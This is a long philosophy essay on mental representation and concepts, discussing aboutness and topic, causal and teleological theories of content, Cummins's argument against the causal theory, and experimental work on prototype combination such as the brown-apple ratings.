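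Stephen Yablo's *Aboutness* (2014) starts from the ways a sentence can be true or false. 'The horse is brown or lame' can be true because the horse is brown, as in worlds 1 to 4, or because it is lame, as in worlds 1, 2, 5 and 6. These two sets overlap, so they aren't cells of a partition. The sentence can be false in only one way, which covers worlds 7 and 8. For Yablo, the subject matter of the sentence consists of its ways of being true together with its ways of being false. Negation swaps the two, so a sentence and its negation have the same overall subject matter.

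Francesco Berto's *Topics of Thought* (2022) leaves open what topics ultimately are. Its chapter *Two-Component Semantics* treats the content of a sentence as a pair, a truth condition and a topic, neither of which reduces to the other. The horse sentences show why a topic does not determine a truth condition. 'The horse is lame or it isn't' and 'the barn is red or it isn't' are both true in all eight worlds, but only the second is about the barn, so a truth condition might not determine a topic either. A critic could reply that we should distinguish their truth conditions by using situations smaller than whole worlds, some of which contain the horse but no barn.

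All these theories keep truth conditions and add topics to them. Yablo wanted subject matter to be a separate factor in meaning that truth conditions constrain but don't determine, and Rothschild (2017) describes Yablo's project as a proposal to add substantial resources to the theory of meaning. The formal theories partly help Cummins, because they make sense of a topic that is not a satisfaction condition and explain how two people with opposite opinions can share a topic. But the shared topic leaves out what they disagree about, so topic might identify a concept of the horse but can't identify the belief that the horse is brown.

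### From sentences to whole bodies of knowledge

The formal theories mostly deal with single sentences, and "entirely about" is too strict for a body of knowledge. What a groom knows about a horse will include something about the barn it sleeps in. Lewis discussed a similar problem in *Statements partly about observation*, in response to empiricists who wanted every meaningful statement to be about what we can observe. He replied that science is partly about observation and partly about hidden causes, and that nobody can credibly split it into a meaningful part and a meaningless one. Knowledge of horses seems to be mixed in the same way. It is partly about barns, and we still need to explain why its topic is horses and not barns.

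*Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) considers bodies of knowledge directly and describes an approach on which a formula's topic is the smallest vocabulary needed to write something logically equivalent to it. 'The horse is brown, and the barn is red or it isn't' is equivalent to 'the horse is brown', so the barn isn't part of its topic. Plebani and Spolaore would include the barn, because on their account a conjunction's topic always includes the topics of both halves. The smallest-vocabulary approach fits the common idea that people's beliefs fall into separate compartments. However, it applies only to knowledge in sentences, so it doesn't explain how a pattern of connection strengths could have a topic.

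Lewis's idea that topics are questions may be more useful to Cummins. A body of knowledge could be about horses if its owner uses it to answer questions about horses, whatever form it takes in the head. An image of a horse can help answer "Where is its tail?" without containing a sentence. But a groom may also use his knowledge of horses to answer questions about a donkey, so we would still have to say which questions the knowledge is for.

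Mathematics also poses a problem for the comparison with books. The truths of arithmetic hold in every possible world, and so do those of topology, the mathematical study of shapes under continuous deformation. All worlds are therefore alike in both respects, so Lewis's account gives arithmetic and topology the same topic, a partition with a single cell. Plebani and Spolaore report that Lewis called this the librarian problem, because a librarian shelves the two subjects separately. Lewis suggested adding impossible worlds, where mathematical truths could fail. Hawke (2017), in *Theories of Aboutness*, tested several theories of subject matter, including Lewis's and Yablo's, against ordinary judgments about what sentences are about, and concluded that none of them met all his criteria. People can usually tell what a book is about, but there is no agreed analysis of aboutness for Cummins to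 use.

### Phlogiston, Venus and Twin Earth

Chemists in the 18th century had a theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. There is no such substance. If we identified representations just by the things they are true of, the concept of phlogiston and the concept of a unicorn would be the same, since nothing satisfies either. A defender of satisfaction conditions can answer that the conditions differ even though nothing meets them, because something would need different properties to be phlogiston than to be a unicorn.

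Topic seems to handle the case more easily, since a library can have one book about phlogiston and another about unicorns, but most candidates for what fixes a topic require a real thing. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so it could not be the source of chemists' beliefs about it. Those beliefs came mostly from fire and rusting metal, which were equally the source of chemists' knowledge of combustion, so source can't distinguish the same chemist's concepts of phlogiston and combustion. Some scholars trace the unicorn legend to travellers' reports of rhinoceroses. If they are right, the source account implies that a child's knowledge of unicorns is about rhinoceroses.

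Partitions do better here, because worlds can differ in how many unicorns they contain even if ours contains none. This assumes that unicorns are possible, which Kripke denied because the legend does not settle which of many possible species would be the unicorn. If he was right, no two worlds differ over unicorns, and the topic of unicorns has the same one-cell partition as arithmetic and topology.

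The names Hesperus and Phosphorus both refer to the planet Venus, and on Kripke's widely accepted view they do so in every possible world. Worlds that are alike with respect to Hesperus are then alike with respect to Phosphorus, so both topics partition the worlds in the same way. If the topic is the planet, someone who doesn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus has only one concept by Cummins's test. Topics therefore fail to separate her representations of Hesperus and Phosphorus, just as satisfaction conditions did.

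Mental files separate her two bodies of knowledge, since she has one file from looking at the sky in the evening and another from looking in the morning. But then the files differ, not their topics. Defining topics by vocabulary also separates the two, but it would separate furze from gorse as well, which are two words for one shrub. Cummins could say that the two bodies of knowledge contain different information. That is probably true, but it distinguishes them by their contents, not their topics.

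Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth case has the opposite structure. Twin Earth is just like our planet, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, called 'water' there too, is a compound XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person here and her double there would have had the same beliefs about a clear liquid that quenches thirst, but Putnam held that their words referred to different substances. Source and everyday use also indicate different topics for the two people. Fit does not distinguish the topics, because the beliefs fit both liquids equally well. If the person from Earth moved to Twin Earth, source and use would indicate different topics for her beliefs, because her knowledge would come mostly from H2O and she would be using it on XYZ.

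This case is a problem for the view that topics explain behaviour. Both people fill a glass and drink, and the explanation of how they do it is the same, so any difference between their topics explains nothing about what goes on inside them. Cummins made a similar complaint about the term |cow|. He can accept that the complaint applies to topics too, because he explains behaviour by the knowledge itself and treats topic only as a rough guide to it. But then topics explain no more than satisfaction conditions do, and his view differs from the alternative in its appeal to stored information.

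A theory that classifies whales as fish is an easier case. It is a false theory about whales, even if some real fish fits more of its claims than whales do. The people who held it learned about whales by hunting them and used the theory to find more, so both its source and its use identify whales as its topic. Defenders of satisfaction conditions can agree, provided the theory doesn't set the condition for satisfying the word 'whale'. If it did, and the condition included being a fish, no whale would satisfy the word.

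### Half-grasped concepts

Tyler Burge introduced the example of someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles, and argued that she can still have beliefs about arthritis. Cummins can agree that arthritis is the topic of her information. It is harder to explain why the topic isn't a wider class of ailments that occur in both joints and muscles, which would fit her beliefs better. The usual answer is that she defers to doctors, who understand the word "arthritis" properly.

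Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, thinks that deference can't explain every case, because people can have thoughts involving concepts that no one fully grasps, which leaves no expert to defer to. He rejects what he calls the achievement view, on which having a thought that involves a concept is exercising an ability or disposition associated with it, such as sorting things into categories or making certain inferences. He argues that this view requires a thinker to grasp a concept fully before she can have beliefs involving it, except perhaps when she defers to others. His alternative is a responsibility view, on which a belief involves a concept if the thinker is subject to a standard associated with that concept, even if she lacks the ability to meet it.

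Cummins's account of understanding resembles the achievement view in making a person's understanding of a word depend on what they know and can do. But he allows understanding to be better or worse, so he need not require full grasp. His account gives no reason, however, to count a poor concept of arthritis as a concept of arthritis at all. A standard of the kind Greenberg describes would provide that reason. But a standard on which it is wrong to count a muscle ailment as arthritis comes close to a satisfaction condition, even if nobody mentally represents it.

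According to Sainsbury (2025), Evans accepted that it is easy to come to use a name to refer to its bearer, but he did not think it was easy to think about the bearer. These views are in tension if using a name this way enables a person to think about its bearer. Sainsbury argues that the tension is real and that removing it requires major changes to Evans's views. So even Evans's account of the source of a body of information leaves open how much someone must know to think about that source.

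Formal models of knowledge represent incomplete grasp differently. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) gives each basic sentence a topic and adds one topic that represents everything the agent grasps. An agent might grasp the horse's colour but not its health, both parts of a larger topic. This represents a person who has considered only some of the questions about horses, but it does not seem to represent someone who has considered a question and gets the concept itself partly wrong, as in the arthritis case.

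### Whether people with different knowledge can share a concept

If a concept is a body of knowledge, a change in what someone knows seems to change the concept. No two people know exactly the same things about horses, so no two people would have the same concept of a horse, and a groom who learned something new about hooves would lose his old concept. Philosophers call a view holistic if it says that which concept a person has depends on everything they believe about the subject, or on everything they believe at all. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that such views make it hard to explain how people agree, disagree or change their minds about anything.

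If concepts are identified by topic, a vet and a four-year-old have the same concept because both have knowledge about horses, just as a textbook and a picture book can both be about horses. They can therefore disagree about what horses eat and still be talking about the same thing. But a concept shared in this sense tells us little about what either of them can do. To explain why the vet understands 'horse' much better, Cummins has to count their bodies of knowledge separately and appeal to the differences between them rather than to the shared topic.

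His other reply is that people's core knowledge will mostly overlap, so their concepts can be similar without being identical. Pollon (2007) makes a related point in *The Measure Of Meaning*, that my concept of dogs and yours can be similar enough for us to say that, in some way, they have the same content. He also discusses a well-known objection, that similarity of content presupposes identity of content. To say that two people share most of their beliefs about dogs, we must already be able to tell when a belief of mine is the same as one of yours. If the belief is that dogs bark, this seems to require that we share the concept of barking. If our concepts of barking are only similar, the same question arises about them.

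Pollon answers that similarity is at least as basic as identity. He argues that strict identity of content commits us to Platonic Forms, which most people would not want, and that it very likely presupposes some notion of similarity itself. His answer would be stronger if similarity could be measured without first counting shared items. Cummins mentions one possible method from research on neural networks. Networks that had learned the same task arranged their internal patterns of activity in remarkably similar ways, even when their inputs used different codes and their middle layers differed in size. The comparison uses distances between activity patterns within each network, so it doesn't require matching individual units first. It may show that two networks divide a set of faces similarly, but not that their patterns are about faces, since a different set of things that resembled one another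 in the same ways could produce the same distances.

Whether topic answers the charge of holism therefore depends on what fixes the topic. If the topic is whatever a person's beliefs fit best, a large enough change of belief can change it, and the view is still holistic. A groom who acquired enough false beliefs about horses might end up with a concept of something else. If the topic depends on where the knowledge came from or what it is for, people can learn, forget and make mistakes while the topic stays the same. The second answer is better, but it makes Cummins's view depend on a relation between the mind and horses that holds regardless of what the person believes about them. Causal and functional theories of reference use the same kind of relation to explain why a term such as |horse| is true of horses.

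## Where satisfaction conditions might come from, and whether detection needs a theory first

On a dark night a man goes out to milk the cow, finds a gelding in her stall and takes it for the cow. A |cow| occurs in his head. Defenders of satisfaction conditions can say that he is mistaken because the gelding does not satisfy |cow|. Without the condition it is harder to say what went wrong. Everything he knows about cows may be correct, and it is still knowledge about cows, so the fault lies neither in the knowledge nor in its topic. (Cummins explains error differently, by how accurately a representation fits what its owner is using it to represent.)

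Satisfaction conditions also explain disagreement. If the man's wife says the animal isn't a cow, she contradicts him only if her |cow| is true of the same things as his. A shared topic ensures that they are both talking about cows, but not that one of them is wrong.

The conditions may also help explain why true beliefs tend to lead to successful action. A complete description of the man's nerve cells and muscles could show how light on his retina leads him to reach under an animal, without mentioning content. But as Shea (2013) points out in *Naturalising Representational Content*, such a description holds whatever the system's surroundings are. The same movements produce milk only if the animal is a cow and not, say, a gelding. To explain why the man usually comes back with milk, we have to mention that the animals he takes for cows usually are cows. Shea therefore treats content as a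 real property of a system that helps explain how the system deals with its environment.

This argument may not apply to every mental process. Knoll (2015), in *Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, argues that psychologists need content to classify states in processes where any belief may bear on any other, as when the man works out why the pail is still empty. Knoll argues that they don't need it for highly encapsulated processes, which use little information from outside themselves. Early vision may be one such process.

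### One term with two reliable causes

If representations need satisfaction conditions, something must determine what those conditions are. Causal theories start from the idea that the mental representation |cow| means cow because cows cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current versions to work by Dennis Stampe in 1977, and illustrates the idea with a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both, so resemblance can't make it a picture of Judy rather than Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

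The gelding example shows why this idea is too simple as it stands. Cows reliably cause |cow| in the man, but so do horses seen in the dark from a certain angle. If a term means whatever reliably causes it, then |cow| means cow-or-horse-in-the-dark. The gelding satisfies that condition, so the man would have made no mistake. The same reasoning would turn any reliable error into a truth. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the unwanted content is a disjunction, an "or". Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984.

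Things other than cows can cause |cow| even when nobody mistakes anything for a cow. The question "What animal moos?" brings |cow| to mind, and an electrode in the brain might do the same. Whenever a cow causes |cow| through the eyes, a pattern of light on the retina causes it too. A causal theory needs a rule that selects the cow from all these causes, and the rule can't mention what |cow| means, because that is what the theory has to explain.

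Counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions, such as daylight and a clear view, excludes the gelding. It doesn't exclude the question about mooing or the pattern on the retina, because both cause |cow| under normal conditions. Fodor also asked why a term that means cow in daylight should mean the same at night. Someone could just as well say it means cow-or-horse in the dark.

### Information and learning

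Fred Dretske's 1981 proposal drew on the mathematical theory of information, in which one state carries information about another if it changes the other's probability. Under Dretske's stricter standard, a signal carries the information that an animal is a cow only if the probability that it is a cow, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is 1. A |cow| that horses can also trigger therefore doesn't carry the information that a cow is present.

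To leave room for error, Dretske held that a term acquires its content during learning. A teacher makes sure that |cow| occurs only in response to cows, which gives the term the function of responding to cows. The man met the gelding after his training ended, so the |cow| it caused was false.

Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He also pointed out that if the learner had met a horse in the dark just before his training ended, it would have caused |cow| then too. So we might equally say that the man learned to respond to cows-or-horses-in-the-dark, and that this never showed during his training. The teacher no doubt meant him to respond only to cows, but that intention already has content, so it can't help explain where content comes from.

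A weaker standard, on which a state represents whatever it correlates with most strongly, would not help. According to Shea, an animal's inner state may correlate more closely with a certain shadow on the retina than with predators, yet predators are the more plausible content. A state can also seem to be about predators when it indicates only a small chance that one is present.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

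Under Fodor's own rule, |cow| means cow if it is a law that cows cause |cow|, and if every other causal link to |cow| depends on that one but not the reverse. If cows stopped causing |cow| in the man, horses in the dark would stop too, since they cause it only by looking like cows. But cows would still cause it if horses stopped, perhaps because he bought a better lantern. The link with horses therefore depends on the link with cows, and |cow| is false of the gelding.

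The question about mooing also causes |cow| only because cows cause it. Margolis (1998), in *How to Acquire a Concept*, thinks the theory stands out because it treats error as one case of a more general fact, that a term keeps its meaning whatever causes it.

Fodor required the dependence to hold at a single time. Otherwise Pavlov's dogs would be a counterexample. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivating is not a thought about food. His appeal to laws also gives him an advantage over the proposal that knowledge is about its source, because there could be a law that unicorns would cause |unicorn| even if there are none. This doesn't help with Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once wrongly believed in, because laws connect properties and not individual things.

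The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to Fodor's rule. An electrode could trigger |cow| without cows, so the electrode's link to |cow| doesn't depend on the link from cows. The retina raises a harder problem. Suppose, unrealistically, that cows always affect the eye through a single pattern of light. If that pattern stopped causing |cow|, cows would stop causing |cow| too. But if cows came to look different, they would stop causing |cow| while the pattern still caused it. By Fodor's rule, |cow| would then mean the pattern and not the animal. In reality cows produce many patterns and sounds, but then there may be no single link on which all the others depend.

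Critics also ask why the dependence should hold at all, since the natural answer assumes the meaning that the dependence was supposed to explain. On that answer, horses cause |cow| only because |cow| means cow and people mistake horses for cows. Shea also suspects that this explanation is circular.

### Biological function and success

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau consider how an organism uses a representation, as well as what causes it. On their accounts, another part of the organism, or another organism, responds to the representation. A certain condition allowed such responses to help ancestors survive and reproduce, and the representation is true when that condition holds. For example, when a honeybee dances in a particular pattern, other bees fly to a particular place. Such flights helped bees in the past when there was nectar at that place, so the dance represents nectar there.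 A dance that sends bees to an empty field is false, even if such dances are common.

In the barn example, this account implies that |cow| is false of the gelding because responses to |cow|, such as fetching a pail, bring benefits only when there is a cow. This holds even if most of the things that cause |cow| aren't cows. That is an advantage over a theory based on reliable causes, because an animal may benefit from raising the alarm at every shadow even if few shadows are predators.

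But the account may not determine a single content. Suppose some rabbits have nerve cells that respond to dogs and make the rabbits freeze. Freezing at anything that looks like a dog would protect them just as well, so the cells might represent things that look like dogs. Millikan and Karen Neander answered that dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes don't. Nicholas Agar replied that the content should then be something like "predator of such and such a kind". By the same reasoning, |cow| might mean a source of milk, so a goat would satisfy it.

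Evolution also seems unlikely to have selected for a mental term for elevators. Fodor doubted that selection could act on individual mental representations at all. Millikan answers that evolution selected the mechanisms that produce new representations, and that these representations get their functions from those mechanisms. This may be right, but then an account of learning has to explain most of why |elevator| means elevator.

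Success semantics defines a belief's truth condition as whatever guarantees that the actions the belief leads to will satisfy the desires behind them. Frank Ramsey suggested the idea in 1927 with the example of a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar it takes to be poisonous, and J. T. Whyte named the view in 1990. Suppose a man believes that the animal in a dark stall is a cow, wants milk, and puts a pail under it. He gets no milk because the animal is a gelding, so his belief's truth condition does not include horses in the dark.

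He might also fail because the cow is dry or the pail has a hole, and he might succeed with a goat. Defenders reply that we must consider all the desires the belief could combine with, and a goat would not do if he wanted to breed calves. His other beliefs, including the one about the pail, must also be true, so the rule applies to beliefs only as a group. It also assumes that desires already have satisfaction conditions. For Papineau, a desire's satisfaction condition is the result it has the biological function of producing.

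Another worry is that the rule makes true beliefs lead to success by definition. If a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees success, we add no information by saying that the man succeeded because his belief was true. We can still learn from the particular condition that his success depended on the animal being a cow and not on the colour of the pail.

None of these rules is generally accepted. Shea suggests that there may be no single rule, because different things may fix content in different kinds of system. A bee's dance and a person's thought about protons, for example, might get their satisfaction conditions in different ways.

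### Cummins's argument against the causal theory

If Cummins is right, no rule for choosing among causes could save a causal theory. Cummins (1997) argues in *The LOT of the Causal Theory of Mental Content* (LOT stands for "language of thought") that the theory conflicts with an elementary fact about perception. The eye contains cells that respond to light, but none that simply respond to cats. To detect a cat, a person has to use what she knows about cats, such as that they have fur and claws. Cummins calls this fact the nontransducibility of distal properties. A distal property is a property of things out in the world, such as being a cat, and a transducer is a device that responds directly to a physical quantity.

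The first stage of his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can't detect cats without a theory of cats.
2. If there is a language of thought, a theory of cats consists of Mentalese sentences such as |cats have fur|, which contain |cat|.
3. If the causal theory is true, |cat| has its content only if the person can detect cats.
4. So if both are true, she needs a meaningful |cat| to have the theory, she needs the theory to detect cats, and she needs to detect cats to have a meaningful |cat|.

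It seems that someone with none of these three things could never acquire any of them. Cummins takes premise 1 to be a fact of psychology, so he concludes that the causal theory and the language of thought can't both be true.

The second stage of the argument is meant to stop a causal theorist from responding by giving up the language of thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cummins reasons that on a causal theory every primitive representation requires some machinery for detecting what it represents. A finite brain has room for only so much machinery, but there is no limit in principle to the number of different thoughts a person could have. She must therefore form her thoughts by combining a finite stock of primitive terms, and their contents must depend on the terms and how she combines them. Cummins takes this to be a language of thought. If it is, the causal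 theorist can't give up the language of thought, and the causal theory must be false.

This second stage is open to question. People can also combine the parts of maps in endless ways, and maps are not made of sentences. Cummins himself argued in other papers that a network can process sentence structure without language-like symbols, as Yates (2012) explains in a review of Cummins's collection *The World in the Head*. If the same holds for thought, a causal theorist could accept the first stage and drop the language of thought.

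Accounts of the first stage differ on what the theory of cats must contain. Yates says it must include the concept of a cat, which creates the circle described above. The encyclopedia, using dogs as its example, emphasises that the theory requires other terms, such as |tail|, |fur| and |legs|. This could lead to a regress, because having fur is as much a distal property as being a cat, so detecting fur would need a theory too.

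### Theories that sustain a link without fixing content

Margolis offers a way to accept premises 1 and 3 without the circle. He agrees that beliefs about cats usually help cats cause |cat|. The law connecting cats and |cat| is not a basic law of nature, so it needs what he calls a sustaining mechanism. His clearest example is a physicist who infers from experimental results that a proton is present. Her theory of physics connects protons with her |proton|. But on Fodor's account, the content of |proton| depends only on the connection, so a physicist with different beliefs but the same connection would have the same concept.

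If a theory only sustains the connection, it may be able to do so before its terms have any content. Suppose a child sees the neighbour's cat and her mind introduces a new symbol, |C9|, which so far means nothing. She stores |C9s have fur| and |C9s have whiskers|. When she next sees something with fur and whiskers, these sentences lead her to produce |C9|. On Fodor's view of computation they do this because of their form, so she can detect cats this way even while |C9| means nothing. Once there is a reliable link between cats and |C9|, and |C9|'s other causes depend on that link, |C9| means cat.

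The three things in step 4 can therefore depend on one another and still arise together, just as two playing cards can lean on each other though neither could stand alone. Cummins needs the stronger claim that the theory must have content before it can guide detection. His opponents have good reason to reject that claim, because on their view meaning plays no direct part in mental processes.

Jason Bridges raised a different objection to such mechanisms in 2006. He argued that if a term means cat simply because cats reliably cause it, no mechanism could explain why cats reliably cause the terms that mean cat. Similarly, no mechanism explains why gold has atomic number 79, since having that number is what makes something gold. But the mechanism only has to explain why cats cause a symbol of a certain form in a certain person's head. The theory of content explains why the symbol means cat as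 a result.

Margolis's second kind of sustaining mechanism gives a reason to doubt premise 1. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still find out whether a tree was an elm by asking someone who could tell them apart. To do that, he had to know whom to ask, but he needed to know very little about elms. The experts do need a theory of elms, as Cummins could reply, but that doesn't require everyone with the term |elm| to have one.

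### Detecting cats without a term for them

Premise 2 is also doubtful. A procedure for detecting cats might test for a certain shape, fur, whiskers and a long tail, and produce |cat| if something passes. The tests don't use |cat|, so a person could use the procedure without already having a meaningful |cat|.

Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, discuss a similar puzzle about learning, which they attribute to Fodor. In one kind of experiment, people sort cards by whether they are "flurg", a made-up word for green, and the experimenter tells them when they are right. To test the hypothesis that flurg things are green, a person must already be able to think about green things. Fodor concluded that people can learn only concepts built from other concepts. But he found that hardly any words have definitions. For example, "paint" does not just mean "cover with paint",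 since a paint factory that explodes and covers some spectators does not paint them. He inferred that nearly all concepts expressed by single words are innate. Adults know at least 60,000 words, and the innate concepts would include ones such as CARBURETOR. Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated such concepts.

Laurence and Margolis answer that we should ask what a particular theory of content requires for acquiring a concept. Fodor's theory requires a mechanism that links the term to the right things. The tests for shape and fur could provide that link without defining what a cat is. A toy cat might pass them, but |cat| would then be false of it. This reply keeps the content of |cat| separate from the knowledge used to apply it, as Fodor wanted, but doesn't require |cat| to be innate.

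The encyclopedia's version of the argument still needs an answer, because |fur| would have to get its content too. The regress could end with properties that the senses detect without a theory, such as brightness and perhaps edges. Margolis expects biology to sustain some of the links in low-level perception without beliefs. But it isn't obvious that a person could get from brightness and edges to fur using only Mentalese sentences.

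She may not need to, because much of the knowledge she uses to recognise cats may not consist of sentences. Cummins allows for this, since he doesn't take a theory to be a set of sentences. Premise 1 is plausible when 'theory' has this broad sense, but premise 2 requires a theory made of Mentalese sentences. A defender of Mentalese can hold that we reason in it, but that other kinds of knowledge determine when vision produces |cat|. Only someone who thinks all such knowledge is in Mentalese has to accept both premises.

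### Rupert and the coining of new terms

Robert Rupert answered Cummins directly in "Coining Terms in the Language of Thought" (2001). He had already worked out some of what such an answer needs in *On the relationship between naturalistic semantics and individuation criteria for terms* (1998), where he argued that a theory of content must be able to identify mental terms without mentioning their content. If we could identify a term only as "the one that means cat", we could not explain why it means cat. Rupert proposed to identify terms using the tools of dynamical systems theory, which studies how systems change over time. On his view, mental representations emerge through causal interaction with the environment.

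This suggests a reply to Cummins that doesn't start with a ready-made stock of terms. A child's dealings with cats could produce both the term and its connection with cats. She would need only a brain that cats could change in the right way, not a |cat| that already had meaning. *Origins of concepts* similarly describes learning as coming to produce a new representation of a property. It counts the process as learning because it is controlled by psychological mechanisms that respond to evidence. This would distinguish acquiring |cat| from catching a cold, even though the child never tests a hypothesis that contains |cat|.

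Rupert also had a rule for what such a term means, which he published in 1999 as the best test theory. It applies to terms for natural kinds, such as cows or gold. A term refers to the kind whose members cause it in the highest proportion of encounters. Suppose the man in the barn has met 50 cows, of which 45 caused |cow|, and 600 horses, of which 60 did so in bad light. Horses have caused |cow| more often, but only 10 per cent of them did, compared with 90 per cent of the cows. So |cow| means cow, and the man was wrong about the gelding.

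On this theory, electrodes matter only if someone has actually used them on the thinker. But if a child has often heard "What animal goes oink?" and has seldom recognised a real pig, the question might trigger her |pig| more efficiently than pigs do. By Rupert's rule, her |pig| could then refer to the question. So a good account of how people coin terms may still need a better rule for what the terms mean.

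The replies to Cummins seem strong enough to answer his charge that the causal theory is circular. A system can use a theory of cats to detect them before |cat| means anything, and that theory need not contain |cat| or consist of sentences. Even if his argument succeeded, it would apply only to accounts that make content depend on an ability to detect things. Success semantics and Millikan's theory don't obviously do so, though Cummins has a separate objection to theories like Millikan's, based on content that a system has but doesn't yet use.

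If the replies succeed, though, they support his view about what explains recognition. On the causal theory, |cat| means cat because cats reliably cause it, and for most people they do so because of what those people know about cats. So a child's having a term that means cat can't explain how she recognises cats. She has that term partly because she can recognise them, and her knowledge of how they look explains how she does it. The term's meaning still matters to whether she is right on a particular occasion, since the same knowledge may lead her to produce |cat| when she sees a crumpled bag in the dark.

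## Whether concepts combine the way satisfaction conditions do

A child who can recognise fish and stripes will usually understand 'striped fish' the first time she hears it. If words have satisfaction conditions, she has worked out that a thing satisfies 'striped fish' if and only if it satisfies both 'striped' and 'fish'. This is the same kind of clause that covered 'brown horse'. A similar clause covers negation, since a thing satisfies 'non-fish' if and only if it doesn't satisfy 'fish'. She can apply either clause to combinations she hasn't met before.

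Bodies of knowledge don't combine the way satisfaction conditions do. Suppose someone knows that fish have gills and live in water, and that stripes are narrow bands of different colours. Putting this together gives her a larger theory about fish and stripes, but not yet a theory of striped fish. Negation is a clearer case. To deny her theory of fish is to claim that part of it is false, for instance that some fish have no gills. That is still a claim about fish, not about non-fish such as bricks or trees. Cummins uses both examples to argue that concepts, as he understands them, don't have the kind of semantics that Tarski's clauses describe.

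### What Fodor and Cummins each infer

Fodor accepts that theories don't combine in this way, but he concludes that concepts aren't theories. He starts from the productivity of thought, the fact that people can think an unlimited number of different thoughts. In his view, only compositionality can explain this. Thought is compositional if the content of a complex thought depends on the contents of its parts and how they fit together. Concepts are those parts, so they must combine by rule. Theories don't, so Fodor takes concepts to be Mentalese words instead.

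Cummins identifies concepts with the knowledge people use to recognise things. Since that knowledge doesn't combine by Tarski's rules, he concludes that concepts don't either.

Fodor still has to explain recognition, though *The Proxytype Theory of Concepts* (2012) points out that he can let theories help connect a concept with the things it represents without making those theories part of its content. Cummins has to explain how people understand phrases they have never heard, and he has no ready-made account.

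### The pet fish argument

Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued against the view that concepts are prototypes, the summaries of typical properties that Rosch proposed. A typical pet is furry and affectionate, like a dog, and a typical fish is grey, medium-sized and undomesticated, like a trout. But a typical pet fish is small and brightly coloured and lives in a bowl, and these properties can't be derived from the first two descriptions. *The red Herring and the pet fish* (1996) gives the general argument that concepts must be compositional because they are productive, and so can't be prototypes, which aren't compositional.

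Fodor and Lepore argued that if people simply learn what pet fish are like by seeing goldfish, then the prototype for PET FISH works like an idiom, which people have to learn as a whole. Fodor later added that PET FISH can't be an idiom, because a pet fish must be both a pet and a fish, whereas "John kicked the bucket" implies nothing about buckets.

Many complex concepts seem to have no prototype. Fodor's examples include grandmothers most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists, and Laurence and Margolis add 'frog or lamp' and 'not a wolf'. 'Not a wolf' closely resembles Cummins's example of the non-fish. Things that aren't wolves have too little in common for anyone to summarise what they are typically like, yet people understand the phrase.

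Laurence and Margolis don't think the argument refutes every theory that includes prototypes. On a dual theory, a concept has a core, which combines by rule, and sometimes also a prototype, which people use to identify things quickly. PET FISH could then have a core that comes from the cores of PET and FISH, and a prototype that comes partly from experience with goldfish. This seems right as a reply to Fodor and Lepore, but it would be of limited use to Cummins, because the part that combines is not the part people use to recognise a fish at a glance. If the core is a definition, the dual theory also has the problem that few words seem to have definitions.

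### Brown apples and the minimum rule

The pet fish argument rests on plausible guesses about what people find typical, but psychologists have tested similar cases. Many early prototype theorists relied on fuzzy set theory, in which a thing belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. Its degree of membership in a combination of two categories is the lower of its degrees in each. If Felix is a cat to degree 0.9 and ferocious to degree 0.8, then he is a ferocious cat to degree 0.8.

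Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1981 that this minimum rule gives wrong results. An apple with stripes is a poor example of an apple but an excellent example of a striped apple, which the rule doesn't allow. The rule also gives the wrong result for contradictions. If the striped apple is an apple to degree 0.3, it is a non-apple to degree 0.7, so the rule assigns it degree 0.3 as an apple that is not an apple, when the degree should be 0.

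These were the two psychologists' own intuitions, so Smith and Osherson (1982) tested them on other people in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*. Three groups of 20 people rated pictures of 48 objects. One group rated how good an example each picture was of an adjective such as 'brown', another of a noun such as 'apple', and the third of the combination. The table gives the average ratings on a 10-point scale for pictures that had the property in question.

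| Type of combination | Adjective alone | Noun alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adjective tells you little about whether the noun applies ('unsliced apple') | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 |
| The adjective counts in favour of the noun ('red apple') | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 |
| The adjective counts against the noun ('brown apple') | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 |

The minimum rule predicts a rating of 3.54 for the last combination, but the actual rating was 8.52. The average of the two single ratings would also be far too low, and even the higher of the two is below 8.52.

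Some of the trouble comes from fuzzy logic itself. *Prototype theory and compositionality* replaces it with supervaluation theory, which considers all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. Most of Osherson and Smith's problems then disappear. For instance, however we draw the line around apples, nothing falls on both sides of it. But the striped apple remains a problem. Wherever we draw the lines, every striped apple is also an apple, so nothing can be a striped apple to a higher degree than it is an apple.

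None of this is evidence against Tarski's rule if the ratings measure only how typical things are. Laurence and Margolis describe an experiment in which people rated 8 a better example of an even number than 34, although they all agreed that a number is either even or not. Similarly, a brown apple can be an unusual apple and still fully satisfy 'apple'. It satisfies 'brown apple' because it is brown and is an apple, even though it is a better example of a brown apple than of an apple.

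### A procedure for changing a prototype

The ratings still need an explanation, and one attempt is particularly interesting for Cummins because it combines stored knowledge step by step. In *Combining Prototypes*, Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988) proposed that an adjective modifies the noun's prototype. A prototype consists of attributes such as colour and shape. Each attribute has a weight, which reflects how well it distinguishes the category from others, and its values have "votes", which reflect how prominent they are.

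In their illustration, the apple prototype has 25 colour votes for red and 5 for green. A particular brown apple has 30 colour votes, all for brown. To compare the two, we count the votes they share and subtract those that belong to only one of them. On colour this gives 0 − 30 − 30 = −60. Shape and texture add 6.25, so the brown apple scores −53.75 as an apple. To form BROWN APPLE, we move all 30 colour votes in the prototype to brown and double the weight of colour. The same apple then scores 2 × 30 = 60 on colour and 66.25 altogether, which makes it an excellent example of a brown apple.

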